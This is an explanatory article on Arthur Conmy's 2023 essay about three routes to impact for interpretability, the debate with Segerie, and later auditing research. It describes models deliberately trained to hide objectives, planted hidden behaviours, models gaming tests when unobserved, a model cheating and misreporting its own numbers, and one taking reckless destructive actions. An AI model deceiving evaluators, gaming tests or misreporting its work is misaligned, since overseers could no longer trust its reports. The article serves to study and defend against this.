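# Arthur Conmy's "Three ways interpretability could be impactful" (2023)

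## The post and the dispute it answered

*Three ways interpretability could be impactful* is a short essay that Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, posted on 18 September 2023 to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked web forums on AI risk. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, and alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Conmy argued that interpretability could lower the risk from advanced AI by three routes. Researchers could use it to catch deceptive models before release, to learn what alignment training does to a model, or as part of training itself. He ranked the last route lowest. At the top of the post, he wrote that he was "somewhat confident" that the arguments together showed interpretability could matter, but not confident in any one of them.

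Conmy wrote the post as a working interpretability researcher. After studying mathematics at Cambridge, he worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in 2022 and 2023. During that time he co-wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced a circuit, a set of internal components that together carry out a task, in the small language model GPT-2 Small. The circuit lets the model complete a sentence about Mary and John with the correct name. Conmy joined Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team in 2023. He was among the engineers who first added interpretability tools called probes to deployed versions of Gemini, the company's main model, according to *Arthur Conmy*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. By June 2026 he was working on Gemini's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

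### Looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Given an input, the network computes more numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. Researchers can read every weight and activation, but the numbers come with no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. Methods that use a network's internals in any way are called white-box, and methods that use only its inputs and outputs are called black-box.

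A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the activations into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally stands for one concept. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. To make a model more cheerful, for example, they can record its activations on cheerful and gloomy text and add the difference.

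Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the alignment method that comes up most often in the dispute. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters see only the answers, so a false answer that convinces them earns as much reward as a true one. Conmy hoped interpretability could help solve this problem.

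### Three sets of data, three routes

Conmy took the names of his routes from a standard practice in machine learning. Suppose an engineer wants a spam filter and has 10,000 labelled emails. She trains several versions of the filter on 8,000 of them (the training set), compares the versions on another 1,000 (the validation set), and keeps the best. She then tests that version once on the last 1,000 (the test set). She needs this last step because the best version probably scored highest partly by luck, so its validation score overstates how well it works. If she adjusts the filter after seeing the test score and tests it again, the test set becomes a second validation set.

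Conmy names three uses of interpretability. Test set interpretability means finding alignment failures in a trained model before release. Validation set interpretability means learning what training methods do, so that researchers can choose better ones. Training set interpretability means using interpretability inside the training process, for instance by rewarding a model when its internal reasoning matches the reasoning it writes out.

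The comparison is loose for Conmy's validation route. A validation set gives the engineer a score for each version of her filter, whereas the validation route gives researchers a better understanding of training, which they must then use to make choices themselves. Conmy offered the analogy lightly and pointed to the distinction in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The analogy fits the training and test routes better. It implies that developers who train a model against a detector can no longer treat that detector's results on the finished model as independent.

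### Earlier accounts of impact

None of the three routes was new. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described a similar set in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). That post was Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah named four benefits, in order of importance.

The first was a "mulligan", golf's word for a free second shot. Before deployment, developers examine the model with every tool they have, and if it has learned the wrong thing, they discard it and train another. The second was that engineers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. The third was that developers could give feedback on how a model reached an answer as well as on the answer itself, though this could produce a model that only looks transparent. The last was "microscope AI". Developers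 would train a model only to predict, never let it act in the world, and study its internals to find out what it had learned. Olah himself doubted that microscope AI could compete with AI systems that act.

Auditing became Conmy's test route, and process feedback became his training route. Deliberate design resembles the validation route, though Olah was thinking about how to build models in general and Conmy about which alignment methods deserve trust. Conmy left out microscope AI. The larger change concerns deception. Hubinger said the mulligan helps so long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Conmy's test route is meant for models that already deceive their evaluators, so it is much closer to the case Hubinger set aside.

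Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) argued that interpretability would help mainly by enabling other alignment proposals, and that researchers should choose projects based on what those proposals need.

The fullest catalogue was Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). A theory of impact explains how a line of research would reduce risk from advanced AI. Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 by his own count (the list now has 20), ranging from auditing a trained model to helping regulators and persuading rival developers to trust one another. He wrote the list in one to three hours and did not claim the entries were equally good. A small discussion group rated "a force-multiplier on alignment research" highest, followed by auditing for deception and auditing in general, and put using interpretability tools in the training objective thirteenth. Nanda also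 doubted that last idea because he expected training to break the tools, but some participants preferred it to auditing.

Conmy credited Nanda with most of the thinking behind the validation route. After posting, he added a note about an earlier, similarly named LessWrong post that overlapped with his and explored more ideas. His own contribution was to select and rank the routes in answer to a critic.

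### Segerie's critique

The critic was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught interpretability to newcomers in AI safety courses. His *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) appeared on 17 August, a month before Conmy's reply. It began as a critique of Nanda's list and grew from there. Segerie admitted that he had erred towards overly strong claims in order to start an argument. Overall, he argued that anything one might want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it.

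He mainly criticized the idea of auditing models for deception, which he called out of reach. He relied on Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only levels seven and eight offer any means against deceptive models, and he judged that the field had reached level two. He argued that taking apart one circuit at a time would not get it to the levels needed. His example was the circuit in Conmy's own paper, which covers the choice of a single word in a small model and would take a three-hour video to explain in full.

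Segerie also did not think that a complete catalogue of features would settle whether a model is safe. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting dangerous guns. A system can also behave deceptively even if no single part looks suspicious. Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a GPT model, it would have found it mostly through ordinary prompting.

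He thought interpretability was a poor guide to future systems too, because its explanations come after the fact. In "grokking", for example, a network that has merely memorised its training examples abruptly begins to generalise. Researchers first noticed this by watching the network's performance, and only afterwards examined its internals to find out why.

Segerie wanted prevention rather than detection. He thought the first AI systems able to plan a catastrophe would have to reason partly in written English, which is far easier to read than activations. He gave a group of hypotheses to this effect a probability of about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who wrote them, had given 20%. Segerie therefore argued that researchers should work to keep AI reasoning readable, and that more people should work on coordination and safety culture.

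His last complaint was about how many people interpretability was attracting. At ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were in interpretability. Interpretability hackathons at Apart Research, another field-building group, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. The organiser of that ARENA round replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, but conceded that the course had perhaps leaned too far towards mechanistic interpretability.

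### The replies

Most of the counter-arguments are in the comments under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Richard Ngo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team before becoming independent, according to the podcast Manifold, began his comment with "Strong disagree" and objected to the post's whole style of reasoning. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its applications. Ngo thought interpretability looked like the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. He granted that, on Segerie's figures, junior researchers were probably giving the field too much weight.

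Segerie replied that this defence proves too much, since it would cover any research programme. Ngo answered that good basic science can be recognised in advance by features such as deep problems, striking phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments, and that interpretability has these features. This is a fair case for doing interpretability, but it does little to settle how many people should work on it. That was a large part of Segerie's question, and Ngo had already partly agreed with him on it.

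Rohin Shah gave a more practical defence of interpretability. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, introduces him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, but he was speaking for himself when he called interpretability a bet on new "affordances", meaning things researchers can do with a model and use to build alignment techniques. In debate, for example, where AI systems argue against each other before a judge, interpretability tools might let each side criticise the other's internal thinking as well as its stated arguments.

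Segerie had warned that interpretability could speed up AI capabilities, and that training a model against interpretability tools teaches it to fool them. Shah also pointed out that both worries apply to any technique for building aligned models. Segerie more or less accepted this. He considered most alignment work less important than governance, and had picked interpretability as a narrow topic on which to practice writing. Much of the dispute was therefore about alignment research as a whole and its share of funding.

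Two other commenters argued on technical grounds. Hubinger, whose ladder Segerie had borrowed, said that the other ways of dealing with deception are even harder. He argued that a model does not have to write out its deception legibly, and that if developers punish it for doing so, it may learn to hide the deception better. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, was closer to Segerie's position, but only on mechanistic interpretability. He thought it would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and he estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200,000 pages.

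Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. Segerie reviewed his own work on LessWrong around the start of 2025. He stood by the claim about predicting future systems. He wrote that "out of reach" had become a little too strong for deception, and that he now preferred to say that auditing for deception is much simpler without interpretability. He thought he had been wrong to claim that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish.

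### What Conmy claimed and what he conceded

Conmy wrote his first draft after reading Segerie, got comments on it from Segerie, and recommended the experience to others. He accepted that interpretability must justify itself by its uses, a demand Ngo rejected in his own answer to Segerie. For each route to impact, Conmy asked whether other methods could do the same job, a question Segerie had pressed.

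Conmy thought other methods mostly could not replace interpretability in the test and validation routes. A model that deceives its evaluators may pass every behavioural test, and the non-behavioural alternatives tend to describe a network by summary statistics such as its overall error. He thought interpretability would add less in the training route because other methods could do the job. Developers already have human feedback, process-based training (which rewards sound steps as well as right answers) and adversarial training (which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail). He told readers with little time to read only about the test and validation routes.

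*Three ways interpretability could be impactful* does not claim that interpretability beats other approaches to alignment, and Conmy makes large concessions to them at the end of an appendix. He thought two other fields sounded more neglected: scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models on work that people cannot easily check, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, design a new virus. He worked on interpretability because he believed he had a fairly strong comparative advantage in it. He guessed that, without other information, new alignment researchers would do better to bet on the evaluations, because that field was very young and 2023 had made it clear that policymakers and coordination between AI companies could make a real difference.

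Conmy and Segerie, then, had similar views on careers, though this was easy to miss. In the comments under *Three ways interpretability could be impactful*, a recent graduate read the post as an attempt to bring more people into interpretability and asked whether it was safe to stake a career on the field.

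## Finding deception in a finished model

Conmy's test route starts when a model seems to have learned something new. Before release, researchers look for inputs that bring out the new capability and ask why the outputs look good. The model may have generalised correctly and be able to do the new task, or it may be giving false answers that convince the people checking them. The researchers use interpretability tools to work out some of the computation behind the answers, which either makes them more confident in the model or uncovers deception. If they find deception, they can retrain the model or show the evidence to others who can act on it.

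Suppose a new model reads a million-line program and reports that it contains no security holes. Nobody has time to check the whole program. To review it properly, the model would have to follow how data moves through the code, but it could bluff just by imitating the way such reports are written. The two reports could read the same even though different computations produced them.

Conmy left the job of telling them apart to "our future interpretability tools". This is hard because an honest reviewer also thinks about how to convince the reader. To establish deception, auditors who found such thinking inside the model would also need to show that the model's verdict did not depend on the code.

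### Blatant, deceptive and obfuscated behaviour

*Three ways interpretability could be impactful* includes a figure showing a model's "dangerous behavior level", a rough measure without units for one specific behaviour, such as designing a new virus or writing software with hidden backdoors. At the low end the behaviour is blatant, so anyone who reads the inputs and outputs can see it and thorough behavioural tests should catch it. In the middle it is deceptive, which means that the outputs look right to evaluators but are wrong. Conmy aimed interpretability mainly at this stage. At the top the behaviour is obfuscated, and he was pessimistic about how much the techniques of 2023 would help there.

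In an appendix, Conmy explained why he expected the stages to come in this order. Training adds and removes rules of thumb gradually, so a dangerous ability should be crude and easy to see when it first appears. Later the model faces tasks so hard that looking right is easier to learn than being right, and ordinary training rewards both equally. Obfuscation comes last because it requires a lot of situational awareness, or knowledge of what the model is and what is happening to it. Conmy called this last step speculative. He expected a similar order from smaller models to larger ones, with several modest jumps between generations rather than one extreme leap. Developers would then encounter deceptive models before obfuscated ones.

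Situational awareness has grown quickly since then. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested one environment, and calls the work very tentative. If low situational awareness delayed the obfuscated stage, the middle stage may be shorter than Conmy hoped. However, the experiment measured only whether the models cheated less when told about a test, which is much easier than hiding a computation from interpretability tools.

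The line between blatant and deceptive behavior also depends on how closely evaluators look. In some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Conmy worried about convincing falsehoods of this kind, but a careful reader caught this one without looking inside the model. Interpretability adds something distinct only where such checking is impossible or impractical.

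### What a detector would add

An invented example shows how much even an imperfect detector could add. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and that all 900 honest models and 95 of the deceptive ones pass the behavioural tests. The tests have only reduced the share of deceptive models from 10% to 9.5%. Now suppose that an interpretability tool catches 80% of the deceptive models that passed and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

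| Models | Honest | Deceptive | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the behavioural tests | 900 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Flagged by the detector | 45 | 76 | 63% |
| Cleared by the detector | 855 | 19 | 2.2% |

A developer who releases only cleared models cuts the risk by more than three quarters. But more than a third of the flagged models are honest, and that share grows if deception is rarer. If 10 of 1,000 models that pass the tests were deceptive, only about one in seven flagged models would be deceptive. A flag might then justify a longer investigation, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company of building a dangerous system.

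The 80% rate must hold for deceptive models that behavioural tests miss, because a tool that catches only the models that already fail those tests adds nothing. Nobody can measure this rate on real models without knowing which are deceptive, so researchers build models with known flaws and see whether auditors can find those flaws.

### Practice audits on models with planted flaws

The best-known exercise of this kind is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never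 to admit this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that could search a representative sample of the training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. The deciding step was finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors, because a team could then read the list of errors.

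Interpretability produced the fastest win. One researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsing the SAE features that became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well. The SAE did better on the harder question of why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes, but features about reward-model errors were active while the model wrote. Switching those features on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared, so they were part of the cause.

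The set-up made the auditors' work easier than usual. Real misalignment might arise from trial and error during reinforcement learning, with no documents that describe it. One of the researchers pointed out in the comments that the planted documents had also made the model unusually likely to reveal their contents. Given an empty prompt, it mentioned reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. The researcher expected a rate of about zero if the documents had been mixed into the original training text. Anthropic concluded that the work had not settled whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

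An open copy of the experiment, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, did not settle the question either. Simple black-box methods failed to find the hidden objective, but an SAE feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the errors. Anthropic ran no auditing game with this copy, so it could not tell whether noticing the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

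In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to study a different kind of flaw. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared features before and after such training and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour and helped to predict which models would show it. They already knew about the misbehaviour from the models' answers, so this is better evidence that SAEs can diagnose a known problem than that they can find a hidden one.

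Games with human auditors are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that an auditor who has played a game once knows the answer, and that auditors differ in skill. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They trained in each behaviour by two methods, using either example conversations or made-up documents, and then used one of two kinds of further training to teach each model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

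With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, black-box ones in which a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the target, raised this above 50%. One of them helped expose a target that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The tool had the target write the user's side of conversations, and it wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. When the agent used those messages, the target flattered it.

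White-box tools did less well overall, though they sometimes found what conversation missed. The best were activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, they beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and they found the opposition to AI regulation in 88% of runs, while conversation found it in none. SAEs helped less often. Sheshadri and colleagues found that good evidence from a tool often did not improve the agent's results. The agent sometimes tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental.

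AuditBench supports Segerie's later view that auditing is simpler without interpretability, but only for flaws that show in the outputs. Its models hid their behaviours only when asked about them. In the right situation they still flattered the user or argued against regulation, so an auditor who tried enough prompts could see these behaviours. Prompting would not expose the model that bluffs about a million lines of code, because a better prompt would only produce another convincing report.

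In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In an automated test, agents that used these descriptions to investigate a deliberately misaligned model beat the baselines. They could succeed without access to the training data, which the losing team in 2025 had also lacked. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

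### Audits of real models

Anthropic first used mechanistic interpretability in a pre-release alignment assessment in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It described the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the document that reports its tests of the model. According to Transformer's 2025 news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When researchers used steering to suppress these features, the model's responses mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

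This is the closest any audit of a released model has come to what Conmy wanted. The model seems to have behaved well in the tests partly because it recognised them, which its ordinary test scores could not have shown. Another possible explanation is that suppressing the features weakened the model's caution as well as its suspicion that it was being tested, since one of the strengthened features was for "rationalism and AI safety".

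Most of what Anthropic has reported from model internals since then also concerns awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that the written descriptions of activations revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The same month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Behavioural tests had shown these actions, and the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive, which is evidence that they were not innocent mistakes.

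The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For this card, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. A second AI then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects that awareness to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

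In cheema's view, the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does, so readers cannot tell how far to discount its good results. This is a serious gap, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or might mention the test and carry on as before. The drop in cheating from 34% to 7% shows the direction and size of the effect on one task, and it came from adding a line to a prompt. A model's internals can show that it recognises a test when it does not say so, but developers still need behavioural experiments to find out how much this changes its behaviour.

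In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. These incidents outweighed any reassurance from examining the models' internals.

### How reliable could detection become?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) systematically, instead of finding them one at a time.

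Neel Nanda, who by then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that the tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and that failing to find deception does not prove there is none. He did not expect black-box methods to be highly reliable either, and wanted interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. He went further in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), writing that it was not yet settled whether interpretability is even useful as a test set. He knew of no lie detectors he trusted, and he considered the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards experimental and "non-load-bearing".

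The evidence since February has weakened the second of these doubts more than the first. Anthropic now applies white-box tools across a whole behavioural audit, and they detect cases where a model is aware of being tested but does not say so. But Amodei's goal requires tools that find most problems, including ones that nobody planted or suspects. On AuditBench, the best tools of any kind found a planted behaviour only a little more than half the time.

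Segerie's alternative was to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. That works only if models do their important reasoning in writing and write it honestly. In *Three ways interpretability could be impactful*, Conmy took existing attempts to make this reasoning faithful as a sign that simple prompting was probably not enough to understand how models reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test and did not say so. These cases support Conmy on the narrow point that a model can leave out something an auditor would want to know. They do not show how often this happens, and reading the chain of thought needs no special tools, so it is still a sensible first check. Developers will need white-box tools more if future models solve hard problems with little visible reasoning or learn to control what it shows.

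### What happens after a model fails

Even with a reliable detector, developers would have to decide what to do after catching a dangerous model. A commenter on *Three ways interpretability could be impactful* argued that catching one is not much of a strategy. If companies are building dangerous AI, the plan would be to stop one company so it can try again, and hope that nobody else succeeds in the meantime. The commenter argued that this works only if the next attempt happens to have a near-even chance of producing a good AI.

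Suppose a company's training method always produces deceptive models, and the company retrains whenever the detector from the example above flags one. The detector misses one in five, so on average it will clear the fifth model, and the company will release a model as deceptive as the first. Retraining helps only if the company also changes whatever caused the deception.

Conmy replied that the commenter was too pessimistic. He wrote that revealing misalignment to the relevant people and preventing a release would be a "pretty massive result" with benefits for culture and policy, and that there would be many more options afterwards. This answers the part of the objection about other developers well, since a proven case of deception could persuade them or their governments to slow down, provided they accept the evidence. A flag that is wrong more than a third of the time would not persuade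 a company with a product to sell. Auditors would need to demonstrate what they found inside the model in a way others can check, as Anthropic did when it switched the features behind the chocolate omelette on and off.

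## Learning what training does, and whether that is feasible

To remove the cause of a deceptive model, a company has to know what its training methods do. Conmy's validation route aims to provide that knowledge, and researchers can pursue it before they have a dangerous model to test. In 2023 he thought the field had little solid evidence about whether existing models were misaligned, or about how far methods such as RLHF would keep working as models grew. Researchers could get more evidence by studying the alignment methods, for instance by looking inside the reward models that RLHF relies on. They could also study how neural networks learn in general.

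Conmy did not want to rely on behavioural tests, again because a model might deceive its testers. He also preferred interpretability to two more general approaches, scaling laws and singular learning theory. Scaling laws predict a model's average error from its size and the amount of training data. Singular learning theory is a mathematical approach to deep learning that measures how complex a trained network effectively is. Conmy expected that neither would show what a network computes, though he thought some other directions were still worthwhile bets.

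### A network that learns to add

His main example was a study of grokking, the abrupt switch from memorising to generalising that Segerie had also discussed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The sums wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%.

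The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/113 for some frequency k, and represents that position by its sine and cosine. It combines the positions of a and b using the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, which gives the position of a + b. The wrap-around takes care of itself, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. For each possible answer c, the network then computes

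cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

The network adds up waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because a single wave barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. If all five waves counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

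Knowing the algorithm, they went back to earlier versions of the network and measured its error when they kept only the five waves, and its error on the training pairs when they removed them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and didn't use the waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the error with only the waves began to fall, and the error without them rose. The ordinary test score stayed flat throughout this period and jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, because the wave algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never made the jump.

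An ability can therefore be forming while the test score stays flat. If dangerous abilities in large models form in the same way, internal measurements might give developers an early warning. But Nanda and colleagues could make their measurements only because they already knew which five waves the finished network used. They also said that they could not predict when the jump would come, that their measurements apply to small networks on one task, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. So Segerie's complaint that interpretability explains things after the fact applies to this study too. Conmy claimed only that the study had somewhat changed how people think about why models end up with one algorithm rather than another, and the evidence supports that claim.

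The commenter who had called the test route a poor strategy thought the validation route came close to "understanding-based safety", by which they meant the belief that people can understand all the important safety properties of an AI and then modify it to make it safe. They considered such understanding very unlikely even with far more resources, and complained of "handwaving" about how it would lead to safety. Conmy replied that he had proposed nothing so ambitious, and that the grokking study had helped people reason about transformers even though it left much about them unexplained. This is a good answer to the objection about complete understanding, but Conmy didn't explain how better reasoning leads to a safer model or name an alignment method that anyone had changed because of the study.

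### Later tests of the validation route

Three papers that Conmy co-wrote in 2026 investigate what training does to a model, and only one required examining the model's internals.

That one concerns subliminal learning, a side effect of training one model on another's outputs. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to cats, then train a "student" copy of the same original model on the numbers. The student comes to prefer cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love cats. The difference was largely a single steering vector, and training gave the student a closely matching one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost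 none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of its preference.

Other researchers had discovered subliminal learning by questioning the students, but nobody could have explained it by reading lists of numbers. The explanation also predicts which preferences will spread. For four of the 16 animals tested, the vector could not steer the original model at all, and students did not pick up a preference for any of those four. Developers could run this check before training a student, though only for preferences they already suspect. Blank and colleagues did not explain the whole effect. In the three models they compared, the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model but not when they adjusted all of the weights.

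Reward models were Conmy's own example of something to interpret, but the method in his later paper on them needs only their inputs and outputs. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest features that a reward model might wrongly favour. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without it. The program kept the best suggestions, varied them and tested the new versions.

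For a leading open reward model, 10 of the 17 final candidates held up on new prompts. One search began with typing errors, which lowered the model's scores, and eventually found that the model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. It also gave higher scores to answers with invented details about events that had never happened. Conmy was worried about this flaw in RLHF in 2023, and he helped to find it without examining the model's internals. Internals may be more useful for repairing such flaws. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) reduced some simple biases by intervening inside reward models, but other biases persisted.

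The most direct way to learn what training did is to compare a model before and after. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested two automatic methods. In the first, a language model read pairs of answers and described the differences. In the second, a separate model with an SAE read the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were more common in one set. Neither method used the internals of the compared models, and the two performed about equally well. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the first, simpler method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens (pieces of words) to 68.

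Both methods failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because the model never expressed this assumption in the conversations they used. Kempf and colleagues thought that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, did look inside the models. They compared each neuron (an individual unit in a network's layers) with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had added. They also examined open models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Of all these results, this one comes closest to what Conmy had in mind, because a developer who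 knows that a method is faulty can choose a different one before relying on it.

It is uncertain whether such cases will become common. In their November survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### Can researchers read what they find?

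One of Conmy's three reasons to think that interpretability could become good enough for these uses was that researchers have complete access to a network. Biologists discovered natural selection and DNA from messy observations, whereas anyone who holds a model can record every input, output and activation without noise. Researchers still have this access, but it helps less with models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model's words are partly random, and each one affects what follows. If researchers change one step and run the rest again, they often get a completely different line of reasoning, so they struggle to tell what the change did. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind described this problem in December 2025 and called the area extremely neglected.

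Conmy also expected models to have "crisp internal representations". Models learn from human writing, and developers train them to be useful to people, so their concepts should resemble human ones. He thought this most likely for general abilities, the kind that worried him most, because they would be hard to build from a huge number of separate rules of thumb. When a commenter asked what "crisp" meant, he said that models would use the same variables as people and tend to combine them in short algorithms. Short algorithms matter because nobody could follow a model that combined too many concepts, even familiar ones. He conceded that the two papers he had cited were not strong evidence.

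Better evidence about the concepts arrived in late 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay offered as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. For years, most of the field had believed that networks have more concepts than neurons and so pack several unrelated ones into each neuron. Researchers turned to SAEs largely to separate them. The best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, that neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

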